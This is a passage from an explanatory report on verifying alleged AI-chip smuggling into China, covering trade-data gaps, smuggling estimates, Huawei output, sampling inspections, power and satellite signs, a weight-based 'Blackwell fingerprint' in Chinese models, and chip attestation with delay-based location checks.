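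Ordinary trade can produce such a gap too. Customs services generally list imports by country of origin and exports by destination. If a Singaporean trader bought a Malaysian-made server and resold it to China, China could record it as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded it as an export to Singapore. Suppose smuggling on this scale would produce a gap this large 90% of the time, and ordinary trade 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 3, so the gap would be useful evidence about smuggling through Malaysia but not about any particular company.

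A jump in one country's trade figures is weaker evidence of smuggling. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% on a year earlier. But the category covers laptops as well as AI servers, and Malaysia was building data centres, which would have raised imports even without smuggling.

Some Chinese buyers publish the evidence themselves. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The records name the buyers, and a university has little reason to invent a purchase of restricted chips, although a contract doesn't prove delivery. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went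 through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total. The 50 shipments are worth less than 0.5% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian customs figures.

The US government decides whether to share the results of its end-use checks, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show that a smuggler can fake a good result. A third country could keep its own records instead. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the US had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Neither the US nor China could secretly alter Malaysia's records, but Malaysia may be reluctant to find missing chips because it has data-centre investment to protect.

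### Estimating a total without access

Researchers outside the industry can't see Nvidia's sales records, so they estimate chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and news stories, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains. They can check an estimate by calculating how many wafers and how much memory the chips would have needed, a method described in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. An estimate that requires more memory than the makers could have supplied is too high.

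Subtracting the chips with known owners from all the chips sold can't show how many were smuggled, because the errors are too large. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%. That mistake was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips ever smuggled into China.

That estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which uses two other methods. It puts the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. The median is 660,000, roughly 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it excludes remote access. The paper uses a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates the total, and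 repeats this many times.

One method starts from diversion. The researchers listed publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted that figure for false or overstated allegations, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had detected. A simplified version shows which step matters most:

- The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers assume that between half and all of these reached China, so take 106,000.
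- Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000. They assume that between none and all reached China, so take 55,000.
- The other cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000.
- The researchers think reporting is about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000.
- If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times that, or about 610,000.

If they detect only 10%, the estimate is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80%, it is 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation of this method gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the range comes from the guess about detection. That guess is weakly supported. It draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its upper end is 80% in the report's main text but 60% in a footnote.

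The other method starts from resale inside China, where dealers advertise fairly openly. The researchers multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by what each might sell in a year, between 204 and 12,000 chips. With 75 dealers, total sales could be anywhere from about 15,000 to 900,000 chips. The simulation lets sales differ between dealers, so it rarely reaches either extreme. After an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers, its estimates still range from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 700,000.

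Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range, but the extra confidence is fully justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. They aren't entirely independent, because both methods rely on investigative journalists and three of the alleged smugglers with sizeable orders appear in both datasets. A cautious reader might therefore use a range closer to 180,000 to 2.3 million.

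Other researchers had already produced estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable", and two brokers may well have advertised the same server. CNAS combined the data with other reports in its own model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, converts chips to H100-equivalents by the same method as Epoch AI. An analyst at ChinaTalk also estimated smuggling. The table gives the smuggling estimates as Epoch AI lists them.

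| Estimate | Period | Central value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

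The estimates overlap, but ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on CNAS's, so they are not three independent findings.

### Why a large total says little about one company

The case that smuggling is large doesn't depend on the median. The Super Micro indictment alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in Epoch AI's data, that is about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents, through one scheme in two months. If only a few thousand chips had ever got through, these prosecutors, the Chinese dealers and the customs figures would all have to be badly wrong.

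Stronger evidence supports smaller counts. One defendant's plea deal supports 1,776 H100s, the explicit allegation in the Super Micro indictment supports 29,000 H100-equivalents, public allegations of every kind support 282,000, and the model supports 660,000. A third state can use the model to judge whether smuggling matters, but it should start from the plea deal if it wants to punish somebody.

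The total doesn't show who uses the chips. If DeepSeek had 20,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, they would be 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate and about 1.5% of the width of its range, so the estimate would look the same whether or not DeepSeek had them. It is therefore almost no evidence for or against the charge against DeepSeek.

A count of smuggled chips can still affect an observer's initial estimate of how likely a company is to have bought some. If smugglers have sold hundreds of thousands of chips in a country, more companies there have probably bought them than if smugglers had sold a few thousand. But this raises the estimate for every large Chinese AI company, including those that bought none. To single out DeepSeek, an accuser needs evidence that would differ between DeepSeek and its competitors, such as a serial number or a delivery record.

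### Counting Huawei's chips

Estimates of Huawei's output are similarly uncertain. The lowest prominent figure is Jeffrey Kessler's 200,000 AI chips for 2025. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 Ascend chips for the same year. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had called 800,000 a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimates. The article argued that US controls should stay because Huawei couldn't catch up, and it used the high number to show that this conclusion held even if Huawei made that many chips.

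Part of the difference may come from what people count. Huawei's 910C contains two pieces of processor silicon, called dies, so a count of dies is twice a count of finished chips. Kessler may also have left out chips that Huawei made from silicon it already had from TSMC. Neither would necessarily explain a fourfold gap.

The answer also depends on which record a researcher starts from. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, started from wafer capacity. It found that Huawei had relied on a stock of dies made by TSMC, and forecast that SMIC's capacity would soon stop being the bottleneck. Wafer capacity therefore gives a high ceiling on chip output. Epoch AI started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, because Huawei can't finish a chip without it and China makes little of it.

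Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of foreign memory before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or about 166 million gigabytes. It estimates that chips made in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, including waste from failed packaging. The remaining 45 million would be enough for about 280,000 more of Huawei's older 910C chips in 2026, each needing 128 gigabytes, if 80% of them survive packaging.

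The result is sensitive to the first guess. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the remainder would support only about 150,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends for 2026, which it converts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. About 230,000 of those chips depend on smuggled memory, an input Epoch AI calls "highly speculative". It inferred the smuggling from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of how many Ascends Huawei expected to ship. That is some reassurance, but the figure is Huawei's own sales target, and Huawei is an interested party.

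A teardown, in which engineers take a chip apart, provides firmer evidence on a narrower question. One teardown of Huawei's 910C found TSMC silicon and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean companies. Engineers would be very unlikely to find these if Huawei had used only Chinese parts, so the finding is very strong evidence that Huawei used foreign components. The teardown doesn't show how many such chips exist.

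The argument that Chinese AI companies must be using smuggled chips because Huawei makes so few is much weaker if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 than if it made 200,000. Neither estimate shows which customers received the chips.

### What 59 chips can tell an inspector

An inspector with access to a site can check a declared chip count without counting every chip. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips and 5% of them are missing. If the inspector picks 59 serial numbers at random from the declared list and asks to see those chips, each has a 95% chance of being present. The chance that all 59 are present is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

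The size of the site hardly matters, because the chance of finding a gap depends on the *share* of chips that are missing. Fifty-nine picks work as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. They work better at very small sites, because the inspector never picks the same chip twice. If five of 100 declared chips are missing, the chance of finding a gap is about 99%.

Smaller gaps take larger samples to detect. To have a 95% chance of catching a site where 1% of the chips are missing, an inspector must check 299 chips at random, or 2,995 if 0.1% are missing. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 were absent, seven random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The checks wouldn't show where the chips had gone, and Epoch AI assumes that anywhere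 from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

One missing chip is also weak evidence of smuggling, because chips break. Suppose an honest operator has 0.5% of its chips away for repair at any time. A sample of 59 would find at least one gap there 26% of the time, compared with 95% at a site missing 5% of its chips, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3.7. Two or more gaps are stronger evidence. The site missing 5% shows them 80% of the time and the honest site only 3.5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 23, which would raise a 30% chance of a violation to 91%. But an inspector who requires two gaps would miss one in five such violations.

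Finding all 59 sampled chips would be strong evidence in the operator's favour. This happens 74% of the time at the honest site and just under 5% of the time at the site with 5% of its chips missing, so it would lower the chance of a violation from 30% to about 3%.

These figures assume that the inspector chooses the sample and that the operator can't prepare for it. A week's notice would give a dishonest operator time to borrow servers or print labels. Inspectors can reduce the risk by arriving soon after they announce the visit, checking sites that share an owner on the same day, and running a test on each chosen chip instead of reading its label. A dummy server would fail such a test. Location reports signed by the chips might one day replace some visits.

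Random sampling can only test a declared list, so even a larger sample can't detect chips that were never declared. If a company declares 50,000 chips and keeps another 20,000 in a building it never mentions, an inspector who checks all 50,000 will find nothing wrong. The result would be the same whether or not the second building exists, so its likelihood ratio on that question is 1. Sampling could therefore test whether a Malaysian data centre still has its servers, but not whether DeepSeek has Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, because China has given nobody a list to check.

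### Making a list to check

Papers on verifying possible AI treaties treat checking that the declared uses of compute are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared uses as separate problems. One of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes six largely independent layers of checks that would together cover both: security features in AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The methods that depend on people could start with relatively little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the chip features and devices until researchers improve them.

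A regime that tracks chips needs a baseline, a first count of what exists and where. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest two ways to get one. Countries could declare their chips and let foreign inspectors count them in the data centres, or inspectors could monitor the factories and follow new chips from there. Security cameras would then confirm that the counted chips had not been moved. Counting by hand needs no new technology but does need access to the sites. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may soon be able to train a model across many small sites.

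In this setting, wafer and packaging records become useful because they can reveal inconsistencies in the declarations, though not where any chip went. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the supply chain is narrow enough to make this practical for Nvidia's chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would increasingly need records from SMIC and Chinese memory makers, which Beijing could withhold.

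A baseline made today would have a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The same data place only 15% of the chips in identified facilities. Counts of Chinese systems are especially incomplete, and staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the public figures as lower bounds.

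The gap in the count would shrink faster as a share of all compute than in absolute size. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continued and a regime registered every new chip, older chips would make up 40% of all compute after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. The share made up of any uncounted older chips would fall at the same rate.

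Their number would fall much more slowly. Companies commonly write off servers over five or six years, and a government hiding chips might run them for longer. If Epoch AI's median is right, smugglers had brought China about as much compute by the end of 2025 as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had then. That much compute would still be enough for serious work several years later. Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute, so a stock too small to worry about today might matter later.

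Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively concealed them, although the larger ones would be hard to hide. They don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's counts, which is the difficulty in this dispute.

A third state could start with a smaller baseline. Malaysia, which plans a disclosure law, could register AI servers as they arrive, using the importer's invoice and the maker's serial numbers, and check random samples at the data centres. Its officials could then check allegations that chips had been diverted from Malaysia, without relying on either accuser. For chips that arrived before the register began, they would have to ask operators for old invoices, and operators who had already sent servers to China would be the least likely to have kept the paperwork.

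## What can power draw and other outside signs prove?

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips a data centre could run, because the chips use a lot of electricity and give off heat that the building has to remove. Such an estimate can show that a site is too small for the chips its owner claims to keep there, but not who owns or rents them. The best evidence so far for the type of chip comes from the numbers inside AI models that Chinese companies have published.

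### From megawatts to chips

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and the processors, memory, fans and network equipment in its server use more. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server uses up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.3 kW per chip. Cooling and electrical losses might add 10% in an efficient building, for a total of about 1.4 kW per H100 in use. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) could therefore run about 70,000 H100s.

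Other assumptions give other answers. Koopmanschap and Barten round to 1 kW per H100, which would put 100,000 chips at the same site. In an older building where cooling adds 30%, the figure would be about 60,000. The type of chip makes a bigger difference:

| Chip | Power per chip, with 10% overhead | Chips at 100 MW | H100-equivalents at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 71,000 |
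| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.0 kW | 51,000 | 115,000 |
| Huawei 910C | 1.6 kW | 62,000 | 49,000 |

The Nvidia rows use the company's figures for its eight-chip servers, and the Huawei row uses analysts' estimates for its 384-chip system. An observer who knows only that a site draws 100 MW can't tell whether it holds 49,000 H100-equivalents or 115,000.

These numbers are also upper limits, since some of the power may go to ordinary servers. The size of a grid connection is a less accurate guide than a meter reading, because operators often reserve more capacity than they use.

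A ceiling is most useful for catching an operator who claims to have chips it doesn't have. If Megaspeed's chips were all H100s in constant use, the 136,000 it reportedly imported would draw about 190 MW, and the 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites about 120 MW. A host government could see a 70 MW difference in the electricity bills. Low consumption wouldn't prove smuggling, since the missing chips might be in a warehouse until a building is ready, but it would contradict an operator who said all the chips were running.

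Power draw is much less help with the remote-access rule of November 2026. The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s, which need roughly 1 MW. B200s with the same total TPP need only about 0.7 MW. At a 100 MW site, that is 1% of the load or less, and a hot afternoon can change the power used for cooling by more than that. Nobody could tell from the site's total consumption whether a Chinese customer had exceeded the threshold.

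### Finding and sizing a site from above

Satellite images are the one physical sign that a government can collect without anyone's consent. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but need access to the airspace, and electricity records need the cooperation of the utility. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, because that is what distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the distinction fades as sites get smaller:

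| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

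Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres can be reliably detected only above about 10 MW. Their main evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

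Cooling towers can help confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but they are a poor way to search a country. About 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one. Suppose every 10 MW data centre has one too. If a third state thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular small building is such a data centre, seeing a tower should raise its estimate to 93%. But if it scans 10,000 small buildings, five of them data centres, it will also flag about 300 ordinary buildings. An accuser who names an address therefore gives other governments something they can check. The American official who accused DeepSeek in February 2026 named only Inner Mongolia, a region larger than France and Germany together. Beijing has made it one of its national computing hubs, so satellite images would show large data centres there whether or not the accusation was true.

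Epoch AI has used these methods on the largest AI sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found candidate sites in public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. This works best where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. Epoch AI's focus on the biggest sites partly explains why it has located only 15% of frontier AI chips.

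Estimating a site's computing capacity is less precise than finding the site. Suppose an analyst counts 20 air-cooled chillers on a roof. Each might remove 0.7 to 1.4 MW of heat, depending on the model, so the site could be using 14 to 28 MW. Because the type of chip is also uncertain, the site might hold anywhere from 7,000 to 32,000 H100-equivalents. Permits and company documents can narrow the range by giving the planned capacity. Infrared images can show whether the equipment is giving off heat, which helps to tell a working site from an empty shell.

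A data centre's utility records would show a steady load day and night, unlike an office's or a shop's. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the US, including one that can reach 500 MW, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A state that relied on electricity records would need another way to rule these out.

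Even a perfect estimate of a data center's size would not confirm most of what Washington alleges. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to use. They would need about 70 MW, so the building would almost certainly be visible in satellite images, but it would look the same if the customer were Malaysian.

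### Meters inside the building

A host that consents to meters inside a site can learn much more. The 750 H100s that draw 1% of a large site's power fill about 94 servers, and a meter on those racks would show whether and when they were running. The operator's contracts would show who was renting them. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their power use, but a figure for a whole site would be less detailed.

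Meters could also help inspectors check what the chips are doing. In the six-layer scheme of Baker and colleagues, one layer combines power meters and similar sensors with a small cluster of chips that both sides trust. The operator declares its work, for example a training run. Inspectors repeat parts of the run on the trusted chips to check the declared results. Then they add up how much computing the declared work needed and compare that with the site's total computing, estimated from the meter readings.

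Suppose a hall of 1,000 H100s runs at full load for 30 days, and its servers use about 920 megawatt-hours of electricity. If inspectors calculate that the declared training run needed 600, about 320 are unexplained. The operator may have run something it did not declare, or the declared run may have been less efficient than the inspectors assumed. If the declared run used 20% more electricity than they calculated, that would explain 120 of the 320 megawatt-hours, and 50% more would explain nearly all of them.

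Baker and colleagues list this calculation among the unsolved problems. The scheme requires predicting how efficiently a given cluster can run a given program and how much power it will draw. It also needs sensors that neither side can tamper with and sealed enclosures for the servers. Its advantage is that inspectors could add the equipment to chips already in use, including Huawei's. The same paper treats satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

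Power readings are much weaker evidence when there is no declaration to compare them with. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while answering users' questions tends to follow the time of day, so a power record might help tell them apart. But two companies training similar models on the same type of chip would leave similar records, so the readings can't identify the customer.

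### Weak signs in published models

DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their models' *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's answers. Anyone can download them without China's permission. The official who predicted in February 2026 that DeepSeek would remove "technical indicators" of American chips presumably had these public weights in mind.

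A model's number format is poor evidence of which chips its developer used for training. Blackwell was the first Nvidia generation with built-in support for 4-bit floating-point numbers, and DeepSeek published parts of V4 in a 4-bit format. But developers can train a model in one format and convert it to another, and 4-bit weights take up less memory on any chip. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running AI models, describes the 4-bit weights as a way to serve the model efficiently. Its software ran V4 on Nvidia chips older than Blackwell, AMD chips and other AI processors.

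Support for a chip is equally ambiguous evidence that a model was trained on it. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei demonstrated V4 running on its Ascend chips on the day of release. This shows that Huawei's engineers had prepared for the model, but not that it was trained on Ascend chips.

Code can be slightly better evidence. A personal wiki, 0xsero's *DeepSeek-V3 and V4*, claims that DeepSeek wrote one of its published code libraries for the data-centre versions of Blackwell and no other Blackwell chips. Engineers who tune code for a chip usually have access to a few of those chips for testing. But a few rented chips would be enough for that, and the engineers might have been writing for foreign users of the model.

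Companies can also disclose which chips they used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the descriptions, code pages and papers of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer it found that reported using Huawei's Ascend chips in its own training documents. Press reports have often said that DeepSeek trains on Ascend, but DeepSeek's model descriptions and technical reports don't mention it. Silence is weak evidence, because a company with banned chips would keep quiet about them and many companies with legal ones do too. Chinese companies also have a motive to announce that they trained on Huawei chips, since doing so pleases Beijing.

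### The Blackwell fingerprint

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue published a method that doesn't depend on anyone's word. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* uses traces of the numbers a model contained before training.

Software fills a new model with random-looking starting values. A number called the *seed* sets the sequence, so anyone who uses the same seed and settings gets the same values. The chip divides the job among many parallel workers, and the number of workers determines where each value goes. In DePue's simplified example, one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same values go into positions 1, 41 and 81.

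The number of workers depends on the number of processing units on the chip. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) gives the counts. An H100, H200 or H800 has 132 units and uses 270,336 workers for a large job. Among the Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148 units and use 303,104 workers, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152 units and use 311,296.

Training overwrites most of a model's starting weights. But the model's vocabulary usually includes some symbols that never occur in its training data, and the weights for those symbols can survive almost unchanged. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that best reproduced the surviving weights, then tested the best combination on weights he had kept out of the search.

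Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched a Blackwell layout, while earlier models from the same four companies matched the H100's generation. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, DePue also ran the standard software on a real B300. The B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected, bit for bit, and an H100 did not reproduce them. According to the Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), the H100 did reproduce all 57,344 surviving values in the older DeepSeek-V3, and the B300 did not.

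Anyone who tries trillions of combinations will find some strong matches by chance. DePue estimated that the best accidental match would reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations above ordinary random variation). The strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so chance does not explain them.

He also published less striking results. The newest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched the older generation, and a model from the delivery company Meituan showed no trace of Nvidia chips. When he applied the method to 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, its results matched every time. But a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting all 24 right, so the tests on physical chips are stronger evidence.

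DePue found one other explanation. An AMD MI300X has 304 processing units, and with only 148 or 152 of them switched on it produces the same layout as a Blackwell. But Nvidia and AMD chips round some calculations differently. In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff reports that the two makers' chips gave different answers for 377 of the surviving values in V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's answer in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue thinks AMD is very unlikely for them, because a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in this odd way. The MI300X also needs a licence for China, so which chip a company used makes little difference under the export rules.

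### Who has checked it?

DePue's former employer, OpenAI, competes with all four companies. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, he said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently checked the results, but he did not name them, and they too are interested parties. Soha also relayed a 14 November analysis that found that the public code repository lacked two of the six models and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue offers his scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request.

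His interest matters less than an unnamed official's because his main claim is easy to test. The weights are public, and anyone outside China can rent a B300. DeepSeek also knows what seed it used, so if the 445 rows didn't match, it could show that in an afternoon. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from the companies in its sources. They might have kept quiet anyway, but at least one of the four would have been tempted to reply to a false claim this easy to refute.

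DePue was less careful on social media than in the report. Laidlaw (2026), in *Never mind the affair. The real NVIDIA scandal is about illegal GPUs*, quotes a post in which he called the findings "conclusive forensic evidence". The report says only that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" that Blackwells did the training. A company could create the starting values on one system and train on another.

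A later model can also inherit its fingerprint from an earlier one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be the same model with further adjustment, so the six models may come from fewer than six training runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code consists mostly of weights from the older generation, but a small part matches the B200 or B300.

The estimates of how many chips the companies used are much less certain. DePue multiplied the size of each model by the amount of training data, then divided by what a Blackwell could process in two or three months at 35% of its rated speed. For V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, this gives 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, which is reassuring because DeepSeek had disclosed 2,048, but this checks the method on only one model. The Russian article reports 4,500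 chips for Kimi K3, while the revised report gives 2,000 to 3,000, so the estimates seem to have changed a lot around publication. According to The Vanguard, the authors said they were not confident in them.

If the estimate for V4-Pro is about right, the cluster needed only 4 or 5 MW. A data centre that small is below the size satellites reliably find, and in a larger data centre the cluster would be only a small part of the site. Satellite images therefore could not have confirmed or refuted the February charge, even if the official had named a town.

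### What the fingerprint does to the accusations

Suppose that, before DePue's report, a third country's government had given a 50% chance that DeepSeek made V4 without Blackwells, 30% that it used Blackwells abroad, and 20% that it had them in China. The fingerprint nearly rules out the first possibility. It would look the same whether the chips were in Malaysia or Inner Mongolia, so the other two possibilities keep their proportions and rise to about 60% and 40%. The chance that DeepSeek had smuggled chips doubles, but renting them abroad is still more likely.

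What outside signs can prove depends heavily on how common renting is. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The share is probably higher for Blackwell chips, because Nvidia can't legally sell them in China.

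DeepSeek did not remove the traces from V4, though the official had predicted it would. DePue recovered no signature from a later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but this does not show that the prediction later came true, because a change of chip, software or training method could also explain it.

Outside evidence gave more support to another American charge. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. Four months later DePue found that Kimi K3 matched the GB200 or GB300. If someone inventing the charge had an even chance of naming the right group of Blackwells, the match doubles the odds that Kratsios had real information. The match doesn't help decide between his two claims, and only the first would involve smuggling into China.

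The fingerprint is no use for judging the June 2025 charge that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, because the H100 has the same number of processing units as the H800, which DeepSeek says it bought legally. It is also no use for companies that don't publish their weights.

Network addresses are one of the few outside signs of where chips are. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported the discovery of chips that Nvidia is barred from selling to China. Nvidia replied that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket". An address in a Chinese carrier's network makes it likely that the chips are in China, though such carriers also run networks abroad. The address doesn't show which company was using the chips.

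## Could chips give evidence about themselves?

A modern AI chip can sign a statement about itself with a secret key stored in its hardware, and someone in another country can check the signature. The statement can show that the chip is genuine, runs approved firmware and is within a certain distance of a known server. Malaysia could use such evidence to clear a data centre that Washington suspects of losing chips. This evidence is much less useful against smugglers, who can leave their chips disconnected. Because the maker vouches for the key, the evidence also depends on a company under the authority of one of the two accusers.

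### How a chip signs a statement

*Attestation* is a signed statement about a chip's identity, software or activity. The chip signs it with a *private key*, a number that never leaves the hardware. Anyone can use the matching number, the *public key*, to check a signature but not to make one.

The process has four steps:

1. In the factory, the maker gives the chip a private key. It also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The key behind all of the maker's certificates is its *root of trust*.
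2. Later, a verifier sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before. This is the challenge.
3. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware and settings, adds its identity and the random number, and signs the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key, the certificate against the maker's root, and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions.

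The random number stops a smuggler from recording an honest reply and playing it back after the chip is gone. The certificate stops anyone from claiming to have a chip that doesn't exist. The fingerprint exposes altered firmware, because changing even one bit changes the fingerprint. The reply doesn't show who owns the chip or who is renting it, since the hardware has no record of either.

Some chips can already do this. Nvidia describes how its chips do it in a post introducing Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring chips in data centres. A program on the server collects measurements, and the chip signs them. Nvidia's own attestation service then compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates with each firmware build, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

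The service attests only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, but without the signature check. It therefore provides no signed evidence about many of the chips in the American smuggling cases.

### What the delay of a reply proves

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby. A verifier can send the challenge from a *landmark*, a server in a known place, and time the reply:

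d ≤ s × (t − p) ÷ 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, t is the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply, p is the time the chip takes to sign, and s is the signal's speed, about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. The formula divides by 2 because the signal goes there and back.

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 8 milliseconds, and signing took 2 of them, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.006 ÷ 2 = 600 km away. That is consistent with a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore. A suspicious verifier would allow for instant signing and a radio link almost as fast as light in a vacuum (300,000 km a second), which raises the limit to 300,000 × 0.008 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the mainland to the north.

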